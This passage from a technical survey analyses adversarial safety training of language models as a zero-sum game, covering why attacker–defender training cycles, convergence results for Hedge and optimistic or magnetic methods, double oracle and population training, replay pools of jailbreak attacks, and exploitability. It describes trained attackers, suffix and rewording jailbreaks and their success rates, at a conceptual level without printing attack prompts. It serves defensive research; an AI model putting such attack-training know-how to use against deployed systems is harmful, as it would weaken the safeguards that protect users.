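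Their theorem applies to zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, in which both players give every action some probability. From almost every starting point, the players' strategies return infinitely often to within any given distance of where they began. This holds even if the two players use different regularizers.

The proof uses a "constant of motion", a quantity that never changes during play. For Hedge, this is the KL divergence of the defender's current strategy from its equilibrium strategy, plus the same divergence for the attacker. Whenever one player gets closer to equilibrium, the other moves away by the same amount. A player's divergence rises at a rate equal to what its current strategy earns minus what its equilibrium strategy would earn against the same opponent. If the equilibrium is fully mixed, the equilibrium strategy earns the value of the game against any opponent.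 The attacker's divergence therefore changes at the rate $u-v$, where $u$ is the attacker's current payoff and $v$ is the value of the game to the attacker. The defender's changes at the rate $v-u$, so the sum stays constant.

This rules out convergence but does not show that play returns near its start. To prove that it does, Mertikopoulos and colleagues describe the state of play by the differences between the strategies' total payoffs. In these coordinates, the dynamics preserve the volume of any region of starting points, and the constant of motion keeps each path bounded. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that almost every path in such a system returns arbitrarily close to its starting point.

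Suppose the developers in the toy game start by sending 90% of requests to the suffix-hardened model, and the attacker starts with its equilibrium mix. The share of requests sent to that model swings between 90% and 10% forever. At 90%, the attacker's best choice is rewording, which has a success rate of 0.56. At 10%, the best choice is suffixes, with a success rate of 0.64. At 50%, no attack has a success rate above 0.40. The average over a full cycle is exactly the equilibrium, but the model the developers deploy depends on when they stop. With a learning rate of 0.1, a small cycle takes roughly 260 rounds, and a large one takes longer.

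Low regret does not mean that the strategies converge. In continuous time they still cycle, even though each player's average regret falls in proportion to $1/t$, faster than any method can guarantee against an arbitrary opponent in separate rounds. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues recall in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (2026) that in separate rounds Hedge drifts outward rather than staying on a cycle, like the simultaneous gradient steps, until the players put nearly all their probability on single strategies.

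If the equilibrium is not fully mixed, the players gradually stop using strategies that appear in no equilibrium and cycle among the rest. Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that play converges only if the game has a unique equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure, meaning that each player uses a single strategy. They call this requirement fairly restrictive, although a game in which the defender has one best answer to every prompt would come close to meeting it.

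Cycling is different from chaos. In a chaotic system, two runs that start almost identically soon end up far apart, which makes both hard to predict. The orbits of the toy game are predictable closed loops. Some learning dynamics are chaotic, but the theorem shows only that play returns.

Cycling also differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill because training on new data overwrites it. Either can bring back a weakness that the developers thought they had fixed. But Hedge cycles even though it tallies how every strategy would have done in every past round, so a perfect record of old attacks is not enough to make training settle.

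### When a long memory slows convergence

Daskalakis and Panageas proved in 2019 that Optimistic Hedge, which counts the latest round twice, converges in the last iterate for games with a unique equilibrium. Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, showed that no bound on the convergence time can hold for all games of a given size. For any small $\delta$, they construct a game with two strategies per player in which the players are still far from equilibrium after $1/\delta$ rounds.

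With $\delta=0.01$, and with their payoffs read as attack success rates, the game looks like this:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 |

Model A blocks both attacks only moderately well, while model B always blocks one and never blocks the other. At equilibrium, the defender uses model A 99% of the time, and the attacker splits its attempts almost evenly between the two attacks.

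Both players start from an even mix. Attack 2 does better against that mix, so the attacker turns to it, and the defender responds by moving to model A. Against model A, attack 1 is better by only 0.01, so the attacker drifts back toward it very slowly. Meanwhile, model A keeps outperforming model B, so its lead in the defender's running totals keeps growing.

Once the attacker uses attack 1 about half the time, model B becomes the better choice. But the defender keeps using model A until the lead it has built up is gone, and meanwhile the attacker shifts almost entirely to attack 1. Model B would now stop every attack, while model A lets 51% of them through. The players then swing back, and the swings shrink only gradually. In one simulation, the first player's probability of playing its main strategy came within $e^{-50}$ of 100%, and Cai and colleagues needed 1,000 digits of precision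 to track it.

The optimistic gradient method handles the same game well because it stores only the current strategy. Once model A's share of requests reaches 100%, the method discards any further evidence for model A, so the defender can react as soon as model B becomes better. This is the "forgetfulness" of the title. The gap, which measures how far the players are from best responding to each other, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds.

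The constant in this bound grows as a power of the number of strategies, whereas Hedge's bounds on the average grow only with its logarithm. With $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes, this bound is too large to be useful.

Slow convergence is a problem mainly when some strategy has a very low probability in the equilibrium. Let $\delta$ now be the smallest probability in a fully mixed equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of rounds optimistic Hedge needs grows like $e^{1/\delta}$, and that no better analysis could remove this dependence. Leaving constants aside, going from $\delta=0.1$ to $\delta=0.05$ multiplies the number of rounds by about 22,000. The smallest probability in the original toy game is 0.4, so optimistic Hedge does not have this problem there. It is much harder to learn to defend in this way against a rare but necessary attack, such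 as one that an ideal attacker would use once in a hundred attempts.

Developers could deploy a checkpoint from a round other than the last. In *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025) compare the last round with the best round and with one drawn at random. For optimistic Hedge in games with two strategies per player and a fully mixed equilibrium, they prove that the gap in the best round shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/6}$. Lazarsfeld and colleagues have since improved this bound to roughly $T^{-1/2}$. The gap in a random round can shrink as slowly as $1/\ln T$, so going from a thousand rounds to a million might only halve it.

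That last result is consistent with the guarantee for averages. The average strategy draws a new checkpoint for every request, so the opposite weaknesses of different checkpoints can cancel, and its gap is small. That cancellation is lost if a developer draws one checkpoint and deploys it permanently, because an attacker can then study that checkpoint and target its weakness. Deploying the least exploitable checkpoint would be safer than deploying a random one, but finding it requires measuring how exploitable each one is.

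Low regret isn't necessary for last-iterate convergence either. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, analyze a version of Hedge with very aggressive lookahead. Each player first computes a near-best response to the other's current strategy, then makes a small update against the opponent's predicted response. In games with a unique equilibrium, the gap shrinks by a constant factor per round, though the factor depends on the game. They prove the method is not a no-regret algorithm, yet it matched or beat the optimistic gradient method in their experiments.

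AdvGame uses a limited form of this lookahead. After the judge picks the better of the defender's two answers, Paulus and colleagues score the attacker's prompt on that answer, so the attacker trains against a defender slightly stronger than the current one. The theorems about optimistic methods don't cover this shortcut.

### Playing the average in every round

Another approach makes the last iterate itself an average. In the reduction that Cai and colleagues published in 2025, each player runs an ordinary learning algorithm but plays the average of all the algorithm's proposals so far, rather than the newest one. The guarantee for averages therefore applies to the last strategy played.

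The difficulty is that the background algorithm needs to know how its options would have done against the opponent's newest proposal, which the opponent never plays. If payoffs are linear, the player can work this out by subtraction. Let $\bar s_t$ be an attack's success rate against the average of the defender's first $t$ proposals. Its success rate against proposal number $t$ alone is

$$s_t=t\,\bar s_t-(t-1)\,\bar s_{t-1}.$$

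If an attack succeeds at a rate of 0.40 against the average of the first nine proposals and 0.42 against the average of all ten, it succeeds at a rate of $10(0.42)-9(0.40)=0.6$ against the tenth.

With exact feedback and optimistic Hedge running in the background, the last iterate's gap shrinks in proportion to $1/T$. But the subtraction magnifies errors. In round 1,000, an error of 0.001 in each of the two measured rates can become an error of almost 2 in the result, which should lie between 0 and 1. When players see only the rewards of their own moves, Cai and colleagues have to add a procedure to estimate the rates, and the guarantee weakens to $T^{-1/5}$.

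For a language model, the reduction would also require averaging all past models in every round. Developers who deploy only once could do this once, at the end. Cai and colleagues mention this approach, which runs any no-regret method for $T-1$ rounds and then plays the average in round $T$. They rule it out by requiring a guarantee that holds in every round, which matters to players when every round counts. A developer who never releases intermediate models gains little from the stricter guarantee, but averaging neural networks is just as hard when done only once.

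### Learning from sampled rewards

In reinforcement learning, players see only noisy rewards for their own moves. Fiegel and colleagues prove that this makes last-iterate convergence inherently slower. If each player also can't see the other's moves, no method can guarantee that the last iterate's gap shrinks faster than $T^{-1/4}$, whereas averages can manage about $T^{-1/2}$. Cutting the gap to a tenth therefore takes 10,000 times as many rounds instead of 100 times as many. (This is for the root-mean-square gap. For the mean gap the limit is $T^{-1/3}$.)

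The proof uses a game in which a player that reaches equilibrium leaves its opponent with nothing to learn from. In terms of attack success rates, it is

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | $2/3-\varepsilon$ | $1/3+\varepsilon$ |
| Model B | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

where $\varepsilon$ is small and may be positive or negative. The attacker should use each attack half the time whatever $\varepsilon$ is. The defender's best mix depends on $\varepsilon$, so the defender has to find out its sign.

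If the attacker plays exactly half and half, both models allow a success rate of one half, and the rewards contain no information about $\varepsilon$. If the attacker's share is off by $d$, the rewards in the two versions of the game differ by an amount proportional to $d\varepsilon$, which takes about $1/(d\varepsilon)^2$ rounds to detect. An attacker that stayed far from half and half would reveal the sign of $\varepsilon$ in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. But last-iterate convergence requires the attacker to approach equilibrium too, so $d$ must shrink to about $\varepsilon$, and the time needed rises to about $1/\varepsilon^4$.

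Fiegel and colleagues also give two methods that reach this limit up to logarithmic factors. One uses strong regularization and computes no average strategy, which would make it the easier of the two to adapt to neural networks.

The lower bound applies less directly to developers because they run both sides of the game and can record every prompt alongside every answer. Fiegel and colleagues note that a player who saw the opponent's moves could estimate each entry of the payoff table and recover a rate of about $T^{-1/2}$. That works for a table with four entries, but not for one with a column for every possible prompt. Since only the final defender has to be good, developers can also let the attacker deliberately play badly during training if that teaches the defender more.

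### What a KL penalty adds

Penalizing both players for straying from a reference strategy can make even simple updates converge. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call their version magnetic mirror descent, because the reference acts like a magnet. If $r_t$ is the expected reward against the current opponent, each player updates its strategy to

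$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_t(y)\big]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{mag}})-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

The last term keeps each step small, and without the middle term the update is ordinary Hedge. The magnet $\pi_{\text{mag}}$ multiplies the influence of earlier rewards by $1/(1+\alpha\eta)$ in every round, so old rewards gradually stop affecting the update, which doesn't happen in optimistic Hedge. When $\alpha$ and $\eta$ are both 0.1, rewards lose about 1% of their influence per round.

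In the game $xy$, with the magnet at zero for both players, the corresponding update is an ordinary gradient step followed by division by $1+\alpha\eta$. With the same values, 100 steps again shrink the distance from equilibrium to 0.61 of its starting value. Sokota and colleagues prove that this type of update converges whenever $\eta$ is at most $\alpha/L^2$, where $L$ measures how much the payoffs change when a strategy changes. The divergence from the solution then falls by a factor of at least $1+\alpha\eta$ each round. If $\alpha$ is zero, the guarantee no longer holds, and gradient steps diverge or cycle.

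However, the players reach the equilibrium of the penalized game. Suppose that the magnet for $x$ in the game $xy$ is at 1 instead of 0. With $\alpha=0.1$, the players settle at a distance of about 0.1 from the true equilibrium. With $\alpha=0.01$, the distance is only 0.01, but the steps must be ten times smaller and the pull is ten times weaker, so progress that took 100 steps now takes about 10,000. With a fixed magnet, the exploitability stays "bounded away from zero" (*NashDreamer*, 2026).

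One remedy is to weaken the penalty gradually or to let the magnet trail the current strategy. Sokota and colleagues tried both on four small games, including two simplified forms of poker, and the last iterate approached the true equilibrium. *NashDreamer* notes that there seems to be no proof that magnetic mirror descent converges with either change. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the magnetic method to language models, in a game where two models compete to give the answer that people would prefer. The players in that game have the same equilibrium strategy, unlike an attacker and a defender.

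AdvGame's equilibrium is unique for a similar reason. If the defender can set its answer to each prompt separately, the KL penalty makes each player's objective strictly concave. This result identifies where training should end, but it doesn't prove that training converges to that point.

Suppose both players in the toy game are penalized, with weight 0.1, for departing from an even mix. The penalized game has a unique equilibrium, but the players never settle there if each one switches every round to the strategy that maximizes its penalized payoff against the other's previous strategy. Near the equilibrium, each round makes any deviation about 2.5 times as large. To converge, the players would need smaller steps or a heavier penalty.

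A heavier penalty can be dangerous if the reference model is unsafe. Consider a prompt on which the reference model gives an unsafe answer 99% of the time, and suppose that a safe answer scores 2 more than an unsafe one, the full distance from −1 to +1. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the odds of an unsafe answer at equilibrium are

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{unsafe})}{\Pr(\text{safe})}=\frac{0.99}{0.01}\,e^{-2/\beta}.$$

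With AdvGame's setting of $\beta=0.1$, about 2 answers in 10 million are unsafe, compared with 93% at $\beta=1$. The share is 1% or less only when $\beta$ is about 0.22 or less.

The outcome depends only on the ratio of the score difference to the penalty, so a judge that scores two answers almost equally has the same effect as a heavy penalty. If the safe answer scored only 0.2 more, a penalty of 0.1 would also leave 93% of the answers unsafe. The most important jailbreaks are those that nearly always succeed against the reference model, and the scores may well be this close on borderline requests.

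### From strategies to weights

All these convergence theorems concern players who adjust probabilities directly, in games where the payoff is linear in each player's strategy or has a similarly simple shape. Training adjusts a network's weights instead. Sokota and colleagues give a version of their update that pulls the weights toward a reference, but their theorem covers it only if the payoff is convex for the minimizing player and concave for the maximizing player. Neural networks generally don't satisfy that condition. For games without this structure, Fasoulakis and colleagues report positive results for some classes and negative results for others.

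Experiments with small networks are mildly encouraging. Sokota and colleagues trained networks by self-play on versions of Hex and tic-tac-toe with hidden moves. They estimated how exploitable each network was by training a new opponent against it for 10 million steps. Networks trained with magnetic mirror descent became less exploitable between 1 million and 10 million steps of training, while those trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, did not reliably improve. The estimates could be too low because a trained opponent may miss the best response. Both games are also tiny compared with the space of possible prompts.

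The negative results don't necessarily apply to language models either. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that exact learners in continuous time return to their starting point, but a network learns from noisy samples. Cai and colleagues constructed their games specifically to make convergence slow, and nobody has shown that safety training resembles those games.

Training a network can also converge to a point that is not an equilibrium, a failure that has no counterpart in these theorems. Suppose that a single weight $w$ controls the defender's choice in the toy game through $x=\max(w,0)-0.5$, a kinked function like those in many networks. If $w$ starts negative, small changes to it have no effect, so its gradient is zero. Neither looking ahead nor counting the last gradient twice helps, because those gradients are zero too. The defender sends every request to the suffix-hardened model,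 the attacker moves to rewording, and the attack success rate levels off at 0.6.

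## Alternating best responses and populations of opponents

Hedge and the gradient methods change a strategy a little at a time. Developers who harden a language model often train it until it resists the latest attacks before they look for new ones. Game theorists call this alternating best response, where each player in turn switches to whatever does best against the opponent's latest strategy.

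*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* describes a schedule with two attacker updates before each defender update. For each of its updates, the attacker writes 16 attacks on each of 96 harmful behaviors, the current defender answers, and a judge marks the successes. The defender then trains on the successful attacks if there are at least four. Wen and colleagues also alternate between the two. They freeze the defender while their attacker trains and treat it as a stand-in for the best possible one.

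This procedure cycles in the toy game, where the attack success rate is 10% or 20% after each defense and 60% or 70% after each new attack.

Averaging over the cycle doesn't help in general. A best response depends only on which option is better, not on how much better, so in any cycling game with two strategies a side, each player uses both strategies equally often. In the toy game, an even mix happens to be the defender's equilibrium strategy. But in the game that Cai and colleagues built to slow down optimistic Hedge, the defender should use model A 99% of the time, which can hold the success rate to about 0.505. Alternating best responses would use model A half the time, and an attacker could reach 0.75 against that average.

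### Weights that keep changing sign

The toy game has no equilibrium without randomization, but the loop can also fail when a deterministic equilibrium exists. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*.

Their defender is a linear classifier. It assigns an input $x$ to class $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the input's features. In class $y$, feature $i$ has an average value of $y\mu_i$, and the features are independent of each other within a class. The adversary can shift every feature by up to $\varepsilon$. If $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, a shift can cancel or reverse the feature's average, and Balcan and colleagues call such a feature non-robust. The trainer chooses the weights that minimize

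$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\;1-y\,w^\top(x+\delta)\big)\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the adversary's shift. The first term penalizes wrong or barely right answers, and the second penalizes large weights.

The adversary's best response is to shift each feature by the full limit $\varepsilon$ in the direction that moves the classifier's score away from the correct label, so $\delta_i=-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Suppose a weak feature has $\mu_i=0.01$ and a positive weight, and $\varepsilon=0.02$. The attack moves the feature's average in class $+1$ from 0.01 to −0.01, so a trainer that treats the attacked data as fixed gives it a negative weight. The adversary then reverses its shift, which raises the average to 0.03, and the next weight is positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight of a non-robust feature never has the same nonzero sign in two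 consecutive rounds.

The flips would be harmless if these weights shrank toward zero. To show that they don't, Balcan and colleagues consider data with one robust feature, which matches the class with probability $p$, and many weak features with averages below $\varepsilon/2$. If $p$ isn't too high, the weak features' share of the total squared weight is always at least

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2+\sum_j(\mu_j+\varepsilon)^2},$$

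where the sum runs over the weak features. The total weight also stays above a positive constant. With enough weak features and a large enough $\lambda$, training therefore never converges. Many weak features together can predict the class better than the one robust feature, provided that the adversary repeats its last move, which it never does.

At equilibrium, the adversary uses less than its full strength. It shifts each weak feature just far enough to bring its average to zero (by 0.01 in the example), and the classifier gives those features no weight. Pushing harder would gain nothing against a classifier that ignores them, and it would give the trainer a reason to use them with the opposite sign. The attacker's 40% share of suffixes in the toy game works the same way. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of their game has the same classifier. Alternating best responses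 can't find it because the adversary always pushes at full strength against any nonzero weight.

The robust classifier is also not a dominant strategy, because a classifier with reversed weights does better against a shift that has already happened. A defender that had one best answer to each prompt, whatever the attacker did, would have a dominant strategy and so an easier problem.

The cure in the linear case is to make the trainer anticipate the attack. Because the best attack has a formula, the trainer can substitute it into the loss before minimizing. A weak feature then adds at most $|\mu_i w_i|$ to the classifier's average margin, while the attack takes away $\varepsilon|w_i|$, so it is never worth using. Balcan and colleagues compared this method with ordinary alternation on artificial data and on handwritten digits:

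| | Alternation | Anticipating the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, no attack | 100% correct | 70% correct |
| Artificial data, under attack | 0% correct | 70% correct |
| Digits 0 and 1, under attack, after 10 rounds | About 20% correct | About 80% correct |

The artificial data had about 2,000 weak features and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time, so a classifier that relies on the robust feature should get 70% accuracy. The classifier trained by alternating best responses appeared perfect on unattacked data but made errors under attack.

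A further test on the digits varied how many gradient steps the trainer took per round. With one step, the two methods were about equally robust. Alternation's accuracy under attack was about 10 percentage points lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three. More steps bring the trainer closer to a best response to the latest attack, and in this test that made the model less robust.

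### How much of this applies to refusals

Refusal training also alternates between attacker and defender, and it probably involves weak features too. Suppose that violent wording is slightly more common in harmful prompts than in harmless ones. An attacker can reverse that correlation by rewriting harmful prompts in mild language and harmless ones in violent language. A defender trained only on the rewritten prompts might then learn to treat violent wording as a sign that a prompt is harmless, and the attacker would respond by putting violent wording back into harmful prompts.

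Other premises also fail for language models, which are not linear and do not have independent features. Xu, Li and colleagues, in *AT-Field*, raise the independence objection even for deep image classifiers, and propose another cause of cycling. An attacked image from one class can look to the network like an ordinary image from another. If the two fall into different training batches, the update on each partly undoes the update on the other. This establishes that updates conflict, but not that training cycles. In the paper's own comparison on a standard set of small images, the last checkpoint was also the best for seven of the nine rival training methods, which is hard to reconcile with strong cycling.

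Nor do language-model trainers compute exact best responses. In the loop run by Zheng and colleagues, each side trains against the other's previous version and pays a KL penalty for leaving its own previous version, so it moves only part of the way. (Their convergence proof for the averages also assumes exact optimization, and the program they run returns the last pair of models instead.)

Developers also rarely train on attacked prompts alone. With the numbers above and a positive weight, an even mixture of attacked and untouched data would give the weak feature an average of zero, since −0.01 and 0.01 cancel, which is close to the equilibrium attack. Self-RedTeam sends half of its seed prompts to the defender unchanged, which may protect the defender in much the same way. The theorem is a good reason not to train to completion on only the newest attacks, but I would not read it as a forecast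 for refusal training.

### Remembering past opponents

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player in the loop responds to the opponent's average play so far. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that these averages converge in finite zero-sum games.

Suppose the toy game starts with the suffix-hardened model facing suffixes, and that the attacker breaks ties by choosing suffixes and the developers by choosing the suffix-hardened model. The developers then use the suffix-hardened model for 3 rounds, the rewording-hardened model for 6, the first again for 12 and the second again for 16. At the ends of these four stretches, the best attack against the average of all models used so far succeeds at rates of 0.60, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which approach the game's value of 0.40. But the newest model is always hardened against only one of the two attacks, so an attacker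 who faces only that model still succeeds at a rate of 0.6 or 0.7.

Double oracle uses its memory more cleverly. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, devised it for a robot that has to cross a room without being seen by hidden sensors. Both sides have far too many strategies to list, but each can quickly compute a best response to any given mixture. The algorithm keeps a short list of strategies for each side and repeats three steps:

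1. Solve the small game in which both sides may use only the strategies on their lists.
2. For each side, find the best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, out of all possible strategies.
3. Add these responses to the lists, and stop if both were already there.

Each round also gives upper and lower bounds on the value of the full game, which is the attack success rate that the defender has to accept. The success rate of the attacker's best response to the defender's mixture is an upper bound, and the success rate of the attacker's mixture against the defender's best response is a lower bound. If neither side finds a new strategy, the two bounds meet, and the small game's equilibrium is an equilibrium of the full game. With finitely many strategies, this must happen eventually.

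In the toy game it takes three rounds:

| Round | Models on the list | Attacks on the list | Value of the small game | Bounds on the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suffix-hardened | Suffixes | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| 2 | Suffix-hardened | Both | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 3 | Both | Both | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.4 |

If the compromise model, which lets either attack through at a rate of 0.3, is added to the game, alternating best responses never find it, but double oracle finds it in the third round. The attacker's mixture is then 40% suffixes and 60% rewording, which succeeds at a rate of 0.4 against either specialist but only 0.3 against the compromise. In the fourth round both bounds are 0.3, and the algorithm stops.

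The number of rounds needed to solve a large game depends on how many strategies matter. On a map with 92 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues needed 30 rounds and 18 seconds, while solving the whole game at once took almost two and a half hours, partly because the computer ran short of memory. At worst, the algorithm lists every strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors. In some games with several turns, the number of rounds grows exponentially with the size of the game.

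*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to neural networks. Its method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), keeps a list of strategies, each of which is a trained network. Reinforcement learning trains an approximate best response to a weighted mix of the old opponents, and simulated matches fill in the table of payoffs. The user chooses the weights. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives alternating best response, equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle.

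Lanctot and colleagues argue that a network trained only against the equilibrium mixture learns nothing about situations that the mixture never produces, so they give every old opponent at least a small weight. A defender trained this way keeps practicing against attacks that a perfect attacker would have given up, which seems sensible when real attackers are not perfect.

### What approximate responses leave of the guarantee

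If best responses are only approximate, a bound on their error also bounds how far the final mixtures are from equilibrium. Suppose every trained attacker comes within 0.02 of the highest success rate possible against the mixture of defenders it trained on, and every trained defender comes within 0.03 of the lowest success rate possible against its mixture of attackers. If neither new network improves on the current mixtures, then switching could raise the attacker's success rate by at most 0.02 or let the defender lower it by at most 0.03, so the mixtures form an approximate equilibrium.

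Nobody knows these numbers for language models. If the attacker's training in the toy game can discover only suffixes, double oracle stops after one round with both bounds at 0.1. It reports an equilibrium, but rewording still succeeds against the model 60% of the time. The algorithm has solved the game only for the strategies that training can find, the same overfitting that occurs in an ordinary loop.

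The payoff table adds a smaller error. With 1,000 conversations per match-up, a success rate of 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

A better optimizer probably can't avoid these problems by solving the min-max problem directly in the networks' weights, because an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. In 2021, Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis studied smooth functions that one player lowers and the other raises, without assuming that the function is convex for one and concave for the other. They proved that even finding a point that is approximately stable against small moves by either player is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game. An algorithm that can only look up values and gradients may need exponentially many look-ups, while finding a comparable point in an ordinary minimization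 problem takes a modest number.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and its proof uses constraints that tie the two players' options together. Safety training usually lacks such constraints. Double oracle mixes whole networks, which makes the small game easy to solve, but the difficulty remains in training each best response and in the number of networks needed.

### Populations of language models

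*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of PSRO to safety training. Its Red Teaming Game has a population of attackers and a population of defenders, all language models with 3 billion parameters. The two sides talk for three turns, and a separate model scores how toxic the defender's answers are. In each iteration, a new attacker and a new defender train against mixtures of the opposing population, and the attacker earns a bonus for differing from earlier attackers.

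Exploitability, here the total that the two sides could gain by switching to their best responses, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 in 15 iterations. It is measured in toxicity scores, so 0.8 can't be read directly as an attack success rate. The success rate of the opening prompts, which came from a fixed dataset, fell from 52% to 1%, while the rate in later turns was about 10% at the end of training. Ma and colleagues describe the result as an approximate equilibrium. Their convergence proof requires the variety bonus to fade to zero and the players' mixtures to change by ever smaller amounts. In the experiment, the best responses came from ordinary reinforcement learning.

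They also argue that populations are necessary because the game is full of cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Their evidence is that the spread of payoffs first grew and then shrank during training. But this can happen without cycles, for instance if the defenders vary in strength at first and end up uniformly strong. Their own matches between models from different iterations suggest steady progress, with later attackers succeeding more often and later defenders failing less often.

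Models trained with populations of opponents clearly beat models trained against one fixed opponent, but that comparison doesn't show whether a single opponent that kept learning would have worked as well.

Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, tested this. They keep four attackers and four defenders, each a small adapter (a set of extra weights) on a shared frozen model. Each side trains in turn against the whole opposing group, and every 50 rounds the program replaces the weakest adapter with a mutated copy or a blend of others. They developed the method for finding security flaws in code and then applied it to jailbreaks, where the defender is a guard that screens for another model instead of a model that refuses:

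| | Attack success rate | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| One attacker and one guard | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Four of each, ordinary training signal | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Four of each, full method | 4.6% | 3.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from having a trained guard at all. Going from one pair to four of each removes a further 2.3 percentage points, and scoring each adapter against its peers on identical prompts removes the last 1.3. Pahwa and colleagues deploy only the best guard, so the gain doesn't depend on running a mixture. But their population is a set of current rivals, with little memory of earlier ones. They bring back past opponents only to measure progress.

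### Storing attackers or storing attacks

A copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. An adapter with 0.1% as many weights takes up about 14 megabytes, and a 200-token attack prompt about a kilobyte. Disk space is a minor concern when the opponents are adapters. Running the matches is a bigger burden, because with 16 models on each side the payoff table has 256 entries, and filling it at 1,000 conversations per entry takes 256,000 conversations. Lanctot and colleagues also note that each new network may have to relearn basic skills that its predecessors already had.

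Replaying old attacks requires neither a payoff table nor the old attackers. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) does this thoroughly, retraining the defender from its initial checkpoint on all the data accumulated so far. This is close to the defender's half of fictitious play. The experiment ran for only two rounds, and the paper warns that more could still cause catastrophic forgetting. R2D2's pool of suffix prompts also preserves old attacks, but for less time. *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), which defends software agents against injected instructions, maintains a population of attacks too, but its search keeps those that still work on the current defender and drops the rest.

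*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) replays past attacks selectively. It stores each successful attack with counts of its successes $s$ and failures $f$ in later replays, and estimates the attack's current threat as $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. It multiplies both counts by 0.9 each round, so older results carry less weight. It favors attacks with high estimated threat, occasionally retries uncertain ones, and deletes an attack once its estimate falls below 0.45 with more than two trials' worth of evidence.

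A new attack enters the pool with one success and an estimate of 0.67. If the defender resists it in the next round, the estimate drops to 0.49. If the defender resists it again in the following round, the estimate drops to 0.38 and the program deletes the attack. The pool therefore keeps attacks that still work and soon drops those the defender has learned to resist. This saves computation, but a defender that later loses the skill can relearn it only if a live attacker produces the attack again.

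Yu and colleagues also propose a measure of forgetting. They take the attacks that succeeded in an earlier round $t_0$ and compute how much their average success rate has risen by round $t$:

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

This measure misses the cycle in the toy game. The success rate of suffixes starts at 0.7, drops to 0.1 after retraining and returns to 0.7 when the developers switch models again. That is no higher than in the first round, so $F$ is zero. Comparing the current rate with the lowest rate since $t_0$ would catch the relapse.

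Their matches between checkpoints are better evidence. Attackers from earlier rounds never succeeded against later defenders more than 1.88% of the time, and attackers from the same round as the defender succeeded between 1.56% and 3.44% of the time. This run showed no sign of cycling. It is unclear how much replay contributed, because the method also rewards the attacker for using varied strategies, and the main comparisons change both at once.

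A stored prompt is a weaker opponent than the attacker that wrote it. A defender can learn to refuse the exact prompts in the pool and still fail on close variants, whereas a stored attacker can write new prompts for requests it has never seen. Replaying prompts also exposes only the defender to past opponents. To avoid overfitting to the latest defender, an attacker needs to train against other defenders as well, as in *GPT-Red*.

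Whether replay is enough depends on what a single model can learn. In the toy game with the compromise model, a defender that trains on an equal number of suffix and rewording attacks will choose the compromise, because its rate of 0.3 is lower than the two specialists' rates of 0.35 and 0.45. Storing one attack of each kind is then enough, and the defender doesn't need a population. Without the compromise model, the same defender has to pick a specialist, and one of the attacks will succeed against it at a rate of at least 0.6 even if it has stored every old attack.

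## Exploitability and how far it can be measured

Keeping old attacks or old opponents is worthwhile only if it makes the defender harder to attack, and the success rate during training doesn't show whether it has. Exploitability is a better test because it measures how much an opponent can gain by finding the best reply.

### Exploitability and the duality gap

The exploitability of a defender is the success rate of the best possible attack against it, minus the value of the game. If $S(\mu,\pi)$ is the success rate of attacker $\mu$ against defender $\pi$, and $v$ is the value, then

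$$\mathrm{expl}(\pi)=\max_{\mu'}S(\mu',\pi)-v.$$

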